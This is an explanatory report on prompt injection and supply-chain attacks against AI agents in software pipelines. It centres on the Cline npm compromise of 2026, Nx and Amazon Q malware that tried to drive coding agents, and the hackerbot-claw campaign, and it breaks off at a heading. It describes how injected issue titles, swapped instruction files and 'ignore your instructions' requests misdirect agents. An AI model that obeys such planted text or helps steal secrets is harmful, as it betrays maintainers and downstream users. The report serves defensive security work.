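# Security incidents involving AI agents in software supply chains

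## How AI agents entered software pipelines and why outside text can misdirect them

Software projects increasingly give routine work to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files and post comments. Agents now sort bug reports, review proposed code changes, install packages and help prepare releases. This work is part of the software supply chain, which includes the source code, outside components, build systems, package registries and updates through which a program reaches its users. Much of what these agents read comes from strangers, and this creates a security problem. Anyone can file a bug report with a popular open-source project, and an agent that reads the report may follow the stranger's instructions instead of those from the people who run the project.

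Software projects began using AI agents because they had too much work for their maintainers. After Google released an open-source agent called Gemini CLI in June 2025, it received so many feature requests and contributions that it used the agent to sort them. That August, it offered the same arrangement to everyone else in *Meet your new AI coding teammate*. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, followed with Agentic Workflows, a product that turns a maintainer's plain-English description of a chore into an automated job. GitHub opened a technical preview in February 2026, with a testimonial from the lead of Home Assistant, a project with thousands of open issues, more than any human could keep track of. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the general release was on 28 October and that GitHub has published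 no adoption figures since. Many projects run agents without that product. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues report in *GitInject* (2026) that a code search in September returned roughly 30,000 automation files that refer to Anthropic's agent alone.

### From a bug report to a released package

Suppose a user of a small open-source library for resizing photographs finds that it crashes on very large files. The project keeps its code in a repository, a store of files with a history of every change. The user opens an issue, a public post with a title and a body, and describes the crash. On most open projects, anyone with an account can open an issue or submit a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the maintainers may merge or reject.

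Opening the issue is an event that can start automation. GitHub's automation system is called GitHub Actions, and each automated job is defined in a workflow, a file in the repository that lists what should happen and when. GitHub's standard examples of workflows include labelling new issues and building and testing every pull request. A server called a runner carries out the steps, each of which is either a script or an "action", a reusable component that somebody else may have written. Programmers call this arrangement a CI/CD pipeline (for continuous integration and continuous delivery), meaning the automation that tests, builds and releases software whenever the project changes.

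Without an agent, the labelling step follows a fixed rule, such as adding the label "bug" whenever the reporter ticked a certain box. A workflow agent is an AI agent that runs inside a workflow, usually with nobody watching it. It reads the issue and chooses a label so the maintainers don't have to. The workflow combines the maintainers' standing instructions with the text of the new issue and sends the resulting prompt to the model. If the issue reports a crash on large files, the model might add a label or post a reply asking which version the user has installed.

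In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified labeller of this sort, adapted from one in OpenAI's public repository. They point out that a stranger's text can influence both what the agent does with its tools and what it writes, which a later, conventional script may then act on. Giving the agent no tools therefore prevents only the first kind of influence.

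The workflow gets permission to change a label from an access token, a string of characters that proves to a service that the holder may do certain things. Access tokens are one kind of secret, a term that covers the passwords, keys and tokens a project stores for its workflows to use. The agent also needs a secret to connect to the model company. The photo library's most valuable secret is probably its publishing token, because anyone who holds it can release their own version of the library. Once the maintainers have fixed the crash, a release workflow uses this token to upload a new version to a package registry, a public store such as npm from which other programmers' tools download components.

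New versions spread quickly because projects also automate updates. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, opens a pull request when a newer version of a component appears. A workflow can also run different code without an update, because the version name it uses can later point to different code. GitHub (2026) addressed that weakness in October with lockfiles, which record the exact code that a workflow's actions should run even if the names move. Automation delivers fixes quickly, but it can deliver a tampered release just as fast, which is why Isbarov and colleagues count every downstream user of a project's packages among the potential victims of an attack on its agent.

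### Prompt injection and script injection

An attacker could always exploit a carelessly written workflow, with or without AI. In script injection, the workflow pastes outside text straight into a command. For example, GitHub Actions inserts an issue title into a script before the runner's command interpreter runs the script, so a title with the right punctuation can end the maintainers' command early and start one the attacker wrote. GitHub's *Script injections* warns maintainers to distrust titles, bodies, and less obvious fields such as branch names and email addresses. The long-established, reliable fix is to pass the title as a value separate from the command, so that the interpreter never treats it as code.

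Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that causes the agent to follow the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. It needs no special punctuation and can consist of ordinary English sentences. According to Wang and colleagues, prompt injection depends on meaning, whereas script injection depends on producing valid code. Checking the issue title for code would therefore not detect a prompt injection.

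The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text entered as data is run as part of a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison complains that people have since confused it with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the model's maker, but prompt injection harms whoever deployed the agent, so a maintainer who confuses the two may wrongly dismiss it as someone else's problem.

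In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that Willison's analogy is itself dangerous. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation and eliminate the flaw. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. The maintainers' request to choose a label and the stranger's account of the crash therefore reach it in the same form, and programmers have no separation to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

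Model makers label the parts of a prompt to distinguish the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how those labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then applied it to a conversation in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was still 85 percent when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as a user's message, because the style of the text had overridden the label.

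The same measurement predicted how often an agent could be made to leak data. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. This probing requires access to a model's internals, so the direct evidence comes from open models, but it is consistent with what others observe without that access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

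Better models have not reliably solved the problem either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents under attack, a grading model classified 19.6 percent of attack runs as compromised on average, while a simpler automated check found 15.4 percent. According to the grading model, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3 percent of attacks, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent.

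Filters offer only partial protection. Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and maintainers might notice fourteen odd issues in a row. But opening an issue is free, and the attacker can choose when to try again.

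David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a component that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In this view, the model is "inherently confusable", so David C suggests limiting what it could do once confused. David C favours a rule, from a social media exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the photo library's agent from labelling issues, since strangers on GitHub ordinarily cannot add labels to other people's projects. Every useful workflow agent is therefore an exception to the rule, and maintainers have to decide how much extra privilege to allow.

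### The lethal trifecta

An agent can be made to steal data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. GitHub applies it to workflow agents, where the private data are secrets and credentials, the untrusted content is issues and pull request comments, and the agent can send information out through web pages, outside services and anything it can write.

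The photo library's labeller meets the second condition by design, because its job is to read strangers' issues. It may also meet the first, even if nobody intended it to. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary workflow job runs in a single trust domain, so an agent that can run commands may be able to find keys in configuration files, logs or the memory of other processes. The agent can meet the third condition without access to the open internet. If it can reply to an issue to ask about version numbers, it could be misdirected into using the same permission to post a secret where anyone, including the stranger, can read it.

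Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft. Willison observes that vendors who fixed such flaws in their products usually did so by blocking the agent's means of sending data out. The test covers only data theft, and agents can do other damage. GitHub's engineers note that an agent with no access to secrets could still flood maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. An agent that reviews code might be misled into approving a bad change, and one that can alter files used by a later workflow could do damage without sending any data out.

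### Four settings that decide an agent's reach

How much harm a misdirected agent can do depends on how maintainers set it up: who can trigger it, what it reads, which tools it has and which secrets it can reach. Wang and colleagues identify a similar set of properties in the reusable components that projects use to build these workflows. They stress that none of these properties is a vulnerability by itself; problems arise when they are combined.

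The number of possible attackers depends on who can trigger the agent. A maintainer can let any account holder start it, restrict it to people who already have write access, or require a person to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing approval stops every attack they studied, but granting it restores the exposure. Requiring approval also removes much of the agent's convenience, because someone must look at each contribution before the agent does.

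An agent triggered by an issue may also read comments, web pages and the files in a proposed change. Many agents also load an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and treat it as guidance from the project's owners. If the agent is reviewing a stranger's pull request, the stranger may have supplied that file. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a way to limit what an agent reads, based on the relationship between a text's author and the project and on any vetting the text has had. This suits an agent that maintains documentation better than one that sorts bug reports, because most bug reports on an open project come from people with no relationship to it.

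An agent's tools determine the most damage it can do. An agent that can only pick one label from a short list can at worst pick the wrong one, while an agent that can run arbitrary commands can do whatever the runner allows. GitHub's product falls between the two. Its agent drafts changes and exits, then a separate job checks the drafts against a list of permitted operations and a maximum number, such as three pull requests per run, and applies those that pass.

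An agent can reach more secrets than the maintainers meant to give it, because everything on the runner shares one trust domain. GitHub keeps the agent in its own container and holds the model company's key in a separate one that forwards the agent's requests, so the agent never has the key. GitHub concedes that coding agents need broad access to compilers and project files, and that each restriction makes them somewhat less useful.

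These protections apply only to GitHub Agentic Workflows and its default settings. GitHub says that maintainers who run an agent directly in an ordinary workflow often give it more permission than the task requires. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the product's safeguards do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so security still depends considerably on how each project configures each workflow.

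### What different kinds of evidence can prove

The strongest evidence that outsiders exploit these weaknesses is an attack in the wild, meaning an attempt against a real project by someone other than its owners or authorised testers, whether or not it succeeds. One such attack shows that someone had the motive and the means. Known cases are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because victims may not notice an attack or may not disclose it, and because open-source projects leave far more public traces than companies do. It can also be unclear what part the agent played, even when the damage is certain.

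A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out to prove a flaw, without harming anyone. It shows that the attack was possible in the configuration they used, on the date of the test. Isbarov and colleagues, for example, ran agents from four providers in live but disposable repositories and found at least one serious flaw with each. They mostly used the providers' published set-ups, but for Google's agent they changed the trigger so that pull requests from outside copies of the repository ran with access to secrets. A project that kept the original trigger would not have been exposed in the same way.

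Scans of public repositories show how often projects combine the four settings unsafely, which single demonstrations cannot do. Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows and reported 496 flaws that an outsider could exploit under the study's assumptions about the attacker. The count excludes private repositories and does not show whether anyone has tried to exploit the flaws.

Attack success rates from controlled experiments transfer poorly to other settings. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. But the contestants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a stranger filing an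 issue would rarely have. The researchers therefore present their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

Tests that use simulated tools can misjudge which attacks work. Isbarov and colleagues compared three existing simulators with live runs of 69 possible attack channels, of which 14 worked. The best simulator classed 10 of those 14 as safe and wrongly flagged 8 channels that real infrastructure blocked. The other two missed all 14. This is a reason to give live tests more weight on questions about workflow agents, but it doesn't show that simulation is unreliable in general, because none of the three simulators was built to imitate a pipeline's runner.

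Adding these kinds of evidence together would produce a meaningless total. If five research teams break the same agent, no attack has occurred, and counting their work as five attacks would make the danger appear to grow with the number of people studying it. A short list of attacks is also poor evidence of safety when scans keep finding exploitable set-ups. Sometimes a researcher demonstrates a flaw that an attacker later exploits, and only the exploitation counts as an attack. For example, Willison recounts in *Clinejection* (2026) that the researcher Adnan Khan reported a weakness before an anonymous attacker used it to publish an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026.

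## The Cline compromise of February 2026

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that runs as an extension to an editor such as VS Code or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of the CLI that installed a second AI agent on users' computers without their consent. The thief probably got in through an issue-sorting agent in Cline's own repository. This is the best-documented attack of its kind, because Adnan Khan, Cline and an outside investigator each published a detailed account.

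### An agent that any GitHub user could instruct

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue. The agent was meant to reply first to new issues and save the maintainers some work. Khan found that two settings were dangerous in combination, because one let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the agent and the other let the agent run commands on the runner. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the prompt.

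The maintainers had also limited the agent's access. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. The only secret it exposed directly was the key through which Cline paid for Claude. A maintainer who looked only at this workflow could reasonably have concluded that a misdirected agent would at worst spend some of the project's money and post a few strange comments.

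Khan tested the flaw on his own copy of the repository. He wrote issue titles that told the agent to install an outside package before continuing, and Claude complied in every attempt. Installing a package can automatically run its author's code, so the model had no chance to inspect that code first. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, and he changed the workflow slightly to record more detail, but the test shows that the agent Cline had deployed would follow a stranger's instructions.

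### From a weak workflow to a strong one

The triage workflow had no publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with a release workflow that did. Workflows use the cache to store downloaded components so that they don't have to fetch them again for every build. On GitHub, all workflows that run on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if they don't use caching themselves. Anyone who controlled the triage job could therefore plant altered files in the cache for the release job to reuse, a technique called cache poisoning.

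The remaining obstacle was that a workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But in November 2025, GitHub changed how quickly it clears out old entries, which Khan says made it possible to replace them within minutes from a single run.

Cline published a test version of its software every night for users who wanted the newest features. The workflow for these nightly releases took components from the shared cache, but the workflow for production releases, which most people install, did not. The nightly workflow also held tokens for Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, and for npm, which distributes the CLI. Any altered file it restored from the cache would run where those tokens were available.

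A thief could also use the nightly tokens to publish production releases. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published the nightly and production versions of its extension under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases of the CLI.

Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for its production release workflow had reduced the exposure. That requirement would have stopped an intruder from starting the workflow, but someone with a valid token can upload a package to the registry without using the workflow.

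As Khan acknowledges, prompt injection, cache poisoning and credential theft were already well known, and Aikido Security had publicly described the same agent misconfiguration under the name PromptPwnd. In his view, the agent mattered because it made the first step of the attack easy. Previously, an outsider who wanted to run code in a project's pipeline usually had to submit a code change or compromise a maintainer, but at Cline they only had to open an issue.

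### Unanswered reports and an incomplete rotation

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to the security address on Cline's website. Another researcher then tried to alert the team on Discord. Khan emailed a Cline developer on 8 January and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January, but neither replied. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number.

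Meanwhile, Khan monitored Cline's public build records. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release runs failed in an unusual way, with a routine clean-up step stopping without producing any output. Khan recognised the pattern because his own open-source tool for demonstrating cache poisoning leaves this trace when it malfunctions. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with his tool, but could not tell whether that person was another researcher or a criminal.

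On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, Khan published his findings, including the signs of tampering. He advised users to turn off automatic updates and not to update the CLI until Cline had dealt with the risk. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began issuing new credentials and revoking the old ones.

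The next day, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded it to the company. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, and that an audit of all releases since 21 December had found no unauthorised ones. It added that users did not need to do anything.

The audit may well have been right about past releases, but Cline was wrong about the tokens. It had replaced those for the two extension stores, but for npm someone had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline says staff checked their work on an npm page that lists an organisation's tokens, which showed none active but omitted the exposed one.

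Cline's correction to Khan is dated 17 February, after the unauthorised release. In it, the company conceded that Khan had been right to doubt its credential rotation and that it should have investigated more carefully. Some later accounts blur this sequence. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says Cline rotated its credentials again on 11 February. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a widely shared article by a company developing a security product for coding agents, goes further and says Cline discovered its mistake that day.

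### What version 2.3.0 did

Someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the CLI at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline's security advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), identifies one modification, a post-install script that added OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that runs on users' own computers and can execute commands and read files there. The CLI program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release.

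StepSecurity, a company that monitors package registries, flagged the release within 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that earlier versions had come from Cline's automated pipeline with a cryptographic record of how they were built, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns people not to use it, and it revoked the correct token the same day. By then, the unauthorised version had been available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads.

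Several analysts rated the harm as low. Plate (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the script never started the background service OpenClaw uses to operate. Plate thought the attack looked more like a prank than a serious attempt to do damage. A reader commenting on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a news item about grith's article, wrote that OpenClaw does nothing until its user connects it to a language model. Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

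Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install secretly because it has broad access to a computer and its background service survives a restart. These concerns matter much less here if, as Plate found, nothing had started the service. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but only versions from before late January had it, and the script fetched the latest one. Plate saw no need for users to change their passwords and keys, while Snyk, which discloses a partnership with Cline, told them to replace any that were accessible on an affected machine. Snyk's advice is more cautious, and following it is little trouble compared with the harm a stolen key could do.

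The official advisory rated the incident low in severity, which fits the damage done but not the access the intruder had. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords. Snyk describes a worse possibility, a tampered editor extension reaching more than five million installations, many of them set to update automatically. If the intruder stole all three tokens around the end of January, that attack was possible until Cline revoked the two extension tokens. By 17 February, only the CLI was still exposed.

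### The claim that an issue title compromised 4,000 machines

The figure of 4,000 reported for this case is StepSecurity's count of downloads, which may be higher than the number of developers' machines affected. One person may download a package several times, and build servers download packages automatically, often onto temporary machines that are later deleted. Most people heard about the case through the headline of grith's article, which said that an issue title had compromised 4,000 developers' machines, and LWN repeated the figure as 4,000 installations. Likhith writes only that developers and build systems that installed Cline in those hours "may have had" OpenClaw installed.

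The number is also close to what ordinary traffic would produce. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of the CLI for the 30 days up to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker therefore seems to have reached whoever was downloading Cline at the time, including its usual automated traffic. Some real computers certainly received OpenClaw, since Microsoft's security team observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody has published a count of the people affected.

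The release ran a command that users had not agreed to, and the word "compromised" is accurate in that sense. Readers would be misled if they took it to mean that somebody controlled 4,000 computers, because there is no evidence of that.

The headline also overstates the role of the issue title. A title could do this much damage only because the agent could run commands, the release workflow trusted a shared cache, the nightly tokens also worked for production, and Cline failed to revoke one of them. That a title started the chain is itself an inference, though a well-supported one.

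### How the thief got the token

Much of the case is well established. Cline confirms that its triage workflow had the flaw and that someone published version 2.3.0 with a token Cline had failed to revoke. Khan's tests show that Claude would follow instructions in an issue title. There is also public evidence that someone tried this on Cline's real repository.

That evidence comes from Michael Bargury, who investigated the case with Raptor, a security tool built on Anthropic's coding agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) describes a deleted issue that Bargury recovered from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. An unknown account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had copied Cline's repository early on 28 January and opened the issue 12 minutes later. The title contained an injected instruction that closely resembled Khan's. Within about five minutes,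 the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues until 31 January, the day the strange failures began in the nightly builds.

None of this evidence shows what happened on the runner. The archive preserves the text of the issue but not the agent's response, and the account's owner had deleted the script that the injected instruction would eventually have fetched. Khan's build failures suggest that somebody had altered the cache. But his tool causes such failures when something goes wrong, so a failed run doesn't prove that the intruder obtained a token from it.

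Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in and writes that "presumably" the same person exploited the flaw and published version 2.3.0. Cline's explanation is similarly cautious. It describes what an attacker could have done with the triage workflow, then reports that a third party used the token. The Hacker News was more definite and wrote that exactly the attack Khan had warned of had happened.

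There is still strong evidence that the npm token was stolen through the triage agent. The injected issue, the build failures, the anonymous email and the release came in the expected order, and the email's claim about the token matched what Cline later admitted. The token might have leaked in some other way, but the build failures would then be a coincidence. It is reasonable to treat theft through the agent as probable and the use of a stolen token as established.

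It is much less clear who did it. Bargury's report attributes with high confidence both the theft and the release to the account that opened the issue. But a draft in Bargury's published *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of the investigation leaves open whether that account or a third party with the stolen token published version 2.3.0. The transcript also shows the draft being corrected for confusing Khan's test infrastructure with the attacker's. The report appeared within two days of the release, and its evidence connects the account much more firmly to the injected issue than to the events of 17 February. Nobody has publicly identified the account's owner or the sender of the anonymous email.

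The motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. Just before targeting Cline, the account's user had tried an ordinary script injection, through a branch name, on a test repository that the software company New Relic had opened to such researchers. The harmless payload also fits this theory. However, Cline had not authorised anyone to test its live repository, and a researcher could have proved the flaw without installing software on strangers' computers, so the release was an attack in the wild whatever the motive.

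### Whether publishing the flaw caused the attack

Cline removed the triage workflow on 9 February, the day Khan published his findings, so nobody could exploit it when the unauthorised release followed on 17 February. The attacker needed only a token obtained earlier. Snyk therefore cannot be literally correct when it writes in its summary that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. That wording, like the timing of the release, encourages the natural suspicion that Khan gave the attacker the idea.

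The other dates support the same conclusion. The unknown account opened its issue 12 days before Khan's article appeared, and the suspicious build failures ended six days before it. An attacker who first learned of the flaw from the article would have had about half an hour to exploit the agent. A nightly release would then have had to use the poisoned cache before Cline stopped its publishing workflows from reading it.

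Khan's research may still have helped the attacker, because the mirror on which he tested the flaw was public. Its test issues, with the injected instructions in their titles, had been visible since 2 January. Bargury argues that the attacker probably found the technique by watching Khan's activity on GitHub, and Khan confirmed that the mirror had been public until recently. The similar wording makes copying likely. Khan later said, in an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, that he had never overtly tested Cline's own repository. That answers the suspicion that he was the intruder, but using a private mirror would have been safer.

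The article may have affected the timing, for instance by prompting a thief to use the token before Cline found and revoked it, but there is no evidence either way. The benefits of publication are clearer. Private reports had achieved nothing in more than five weeks, whereas the article led Cline to close the route within 30 minutes and to revoke two of the three tokens. If the intruder already had those two tokens, publishing the flaw prevented a much larger attack through the editor extensions.

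### Where the chain could have been broken

If the thief did get in through the triage agent, Cline could have stopped the attack at the first step by allowing only trusted contributors to trigger the agent, but the agent existed to answer strangers. Removing its ability to run commands would have interfered less with that purpose. Khan recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and performing the few GitHub operations it needs. A stranger might still have persuaded such an agent to post something foolish, but could not have used it to plant files in the cache.

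Snyk also advises projects never to insert text from outsiders directly into a prompt. This would have been a much weaker safeguard, because an agent that sorts issues has to read their titles at some point.

The intruder next exploited the cache. If the nightly workflow had downloaded its components afresh, as Khan recommends for any job that holds publishing tokens, the intruder would have been stuck in the triage job, though builds would have taken a few minutes longer. Separate tokens for nightly versions, with a different publisher identity and npm package, would also have limited the damage. A thief could then have attacked the people who test new features but not everyone who uses Cline.

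Cline also had time to act before the attack. Khan's first report arrived 27 days before the injected issue, and the fix took half an hour. Cline called its slow response unacceptable. According to grith's summary of the post-mortem, Cline has since begun work on a formal process with deadlines for handling reports and has commissioned outside audits of its pipeline.

Revoking the right token would also have prevented the release of 17 February, however the thief had obtained it. Cline mistakenly believed it had done this. Checking a list of active tokens did not reveal the mistake, but trying to log in with the old token would have. Cline has since added requirements for verifying that a rotation has worked.

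The other was to make npm refuse such tokens. With trusted publishing, a project's pipeline proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal. grith writes that Cline was not using this method and that adopting it would by itself have prevented the attack. But Likhith found that earlier releases had used it, and Plate infers from the package's records that Cline had turned it on without turning the old method off, which would explain why the stolen token still worked.

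## Other attacks in the wild, with and without an agent

The intruder at Cline probably got in through an AI agent. Three other well-documented attacks on software projects also involved agents, but the successful intrusions began elsewhere. In two of them, malware tried to use agents already installed on victims' computers. In the third, an attacker that claimed to be an AI agent broke into ordinary workflows but failed to misdirect the agents it targeted.

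### Malware that used the victim's own agent

In July 2025, an attacker planted code in Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the VS Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic release delivered that code to users in version 1.84.0. AWS does not explain how the attacker obtained the token.

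The planted code ran when the extension started and tried to call the assistant's command-line tool on the user's computer, according to RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the public vulnerability record. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, reports that the code contained instructions for the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS says no customers lost data. Only this mistake by the attacker protected users, so it is unknown whether the assistant would have obeyed. AWS replaced the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version.

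The following month, attackers used the same idea in malware that did run. They targeted Nx, a JavaScript build tool that, according to Snyk, has millions of weekly downloads. BeyondMachines traces the intrusion to a workflow that the project added on 21 August 2025. The attackers opened a pull request with a command in its title, and the workflow ran the command. According to Datadog Security Labs, the flaw also involved a trigger that ran the workflow with the project's own permissions even though a stranger had submitted the change. The attackers stole an npm publishing token and used it to release eight malicious versions of Nx.

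Those versions were available for just over five hours from the evening of 26 August. A script that ran on installation searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to help with the search. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* explains that Nx's own VS Code extension automatically installed the malicious versions for many victims.

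The Hacker News (2025) reported that 2,349 distinct secrets had leaked, mostly GitHub credentials, and that investigators had found 1,346 repositories carrying the attackers' label. These figures cover everything the malware took, so they don't measure what the agents contributed. Two days after the release, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to enter victims' accounts and make some private repositories public. By then, the Nx team had revoked its publishing tokens, adopted trusted publishing and begun requiring approval before outsiders' contributions could start certain pipelines.

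Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to find and steal data. The Amazon Q code had tried to use one a month earlier, but for a different purpose and without success. In both cases, the attacker could run code on the victim's machine before any agent was involved. Such code can delete or search files by itself, so the agent was convenient but not necessary. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this use of agents to an older practice called "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already installed instead of bringing their own.

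### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Days after the unauthorised Cline release, a new GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows at well-known projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets between 21 February and 2 March, but the list is incomplete. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, examined the account's activity log and found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. They work for the monitoring company Datadog, which was one of the victims.

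The account exploited ordinary flaws in the projects' workflows. Some projects ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's permissions. Others inserted unchecked branch or file names into commands. At Akri, a project for connecting devices to computing clusters, any GitHub user could start the vulnerable workflow by posting a comment.

Sharma says in different places that the account ran code at four, five or six of its seven targets. Four cases are well established: Akri, the popular resource list awesome-go, the security scanner Trivy, and Datadog, which confirmed its own case. The Microsoft case is probable, because a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. At the Python interpreter RustPython, the runner began to process the attacker's command, but an encoding error kept the command from working as intended.

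Trivy suffered the worst damage. The account stole an access token through a workflow that gave outside code the project's permissions, and 19 minutes later someone used the token to change the repository directly. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, said the token also allowed someone to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file to the project's page in an extension store. Aqua restored the repository and revoked the token used for the extension. It said people who had installed Trivy through container images or package managers should not have been affected.

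Datadog suffered less damage. It screens proposed changes with a language model, which flagged the first malicious pull request 33 seconds after it appeared. By then, the vulnerable workflow had already tried to run the attacker's command. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded, and the account pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Company-wide rules prevented it from altering the main branch, and the workflow held no critical secrets. These older restrictions did more to limit the damage than the warning, which came too late to stop the automated workflow.

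#### Attempts to misdirect two agents

The account also tried prompt injection against two projects that used Claude in their workflows. One of them, ambient-code/platform, had an agent that reviewed pull requests. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and its workflow had write access to the repository and loaded the agent's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from the submitter's copy. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the file's contents with instructions to vandalise the project's front page and post a false approval. A second pull request presented similar instructions as the project's normal review guidelines.

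Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the reviewer, refused both times and warned the maintainers not to merge the changes. Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign. But by Sharma's account, the workflow also limited the agent to a few commands, which would have stopped it from editing files or committing changes even if it had tried to follow the instructions. It could still comment on pull requests, so a misdirected agent could have posted the false approval.

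At Datadog, the account opened two issues aimed at an agent that assigns bug reports to teams. In one, the attacker told the agent to add a label to every open issue. In the other, the attacker told it to add an entry to the file that lists who must review changes, although the entry named a nonexistent team and would have given nobody any power. The attacker also told the agent to ignore specific parts of its standing instructions, and so had evidently read them. The agent recognised both attempts and continued sorting bug reports. According to Hamsen and colleagues, even a successful injection would not have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker change the code.

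Four refusals are encouraging but weak evidence. Both issues openly told the agent to disregard its instructions, which makes an injection easier to recognise. Hamsen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own tests, which estimated that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7 percent chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. The figure was 40.7 percent for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4 percent within only ten attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Even a model that an attacker could mislead with repeated attempts would usually refuse the first four.

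#### Whether the attacker was really an agent

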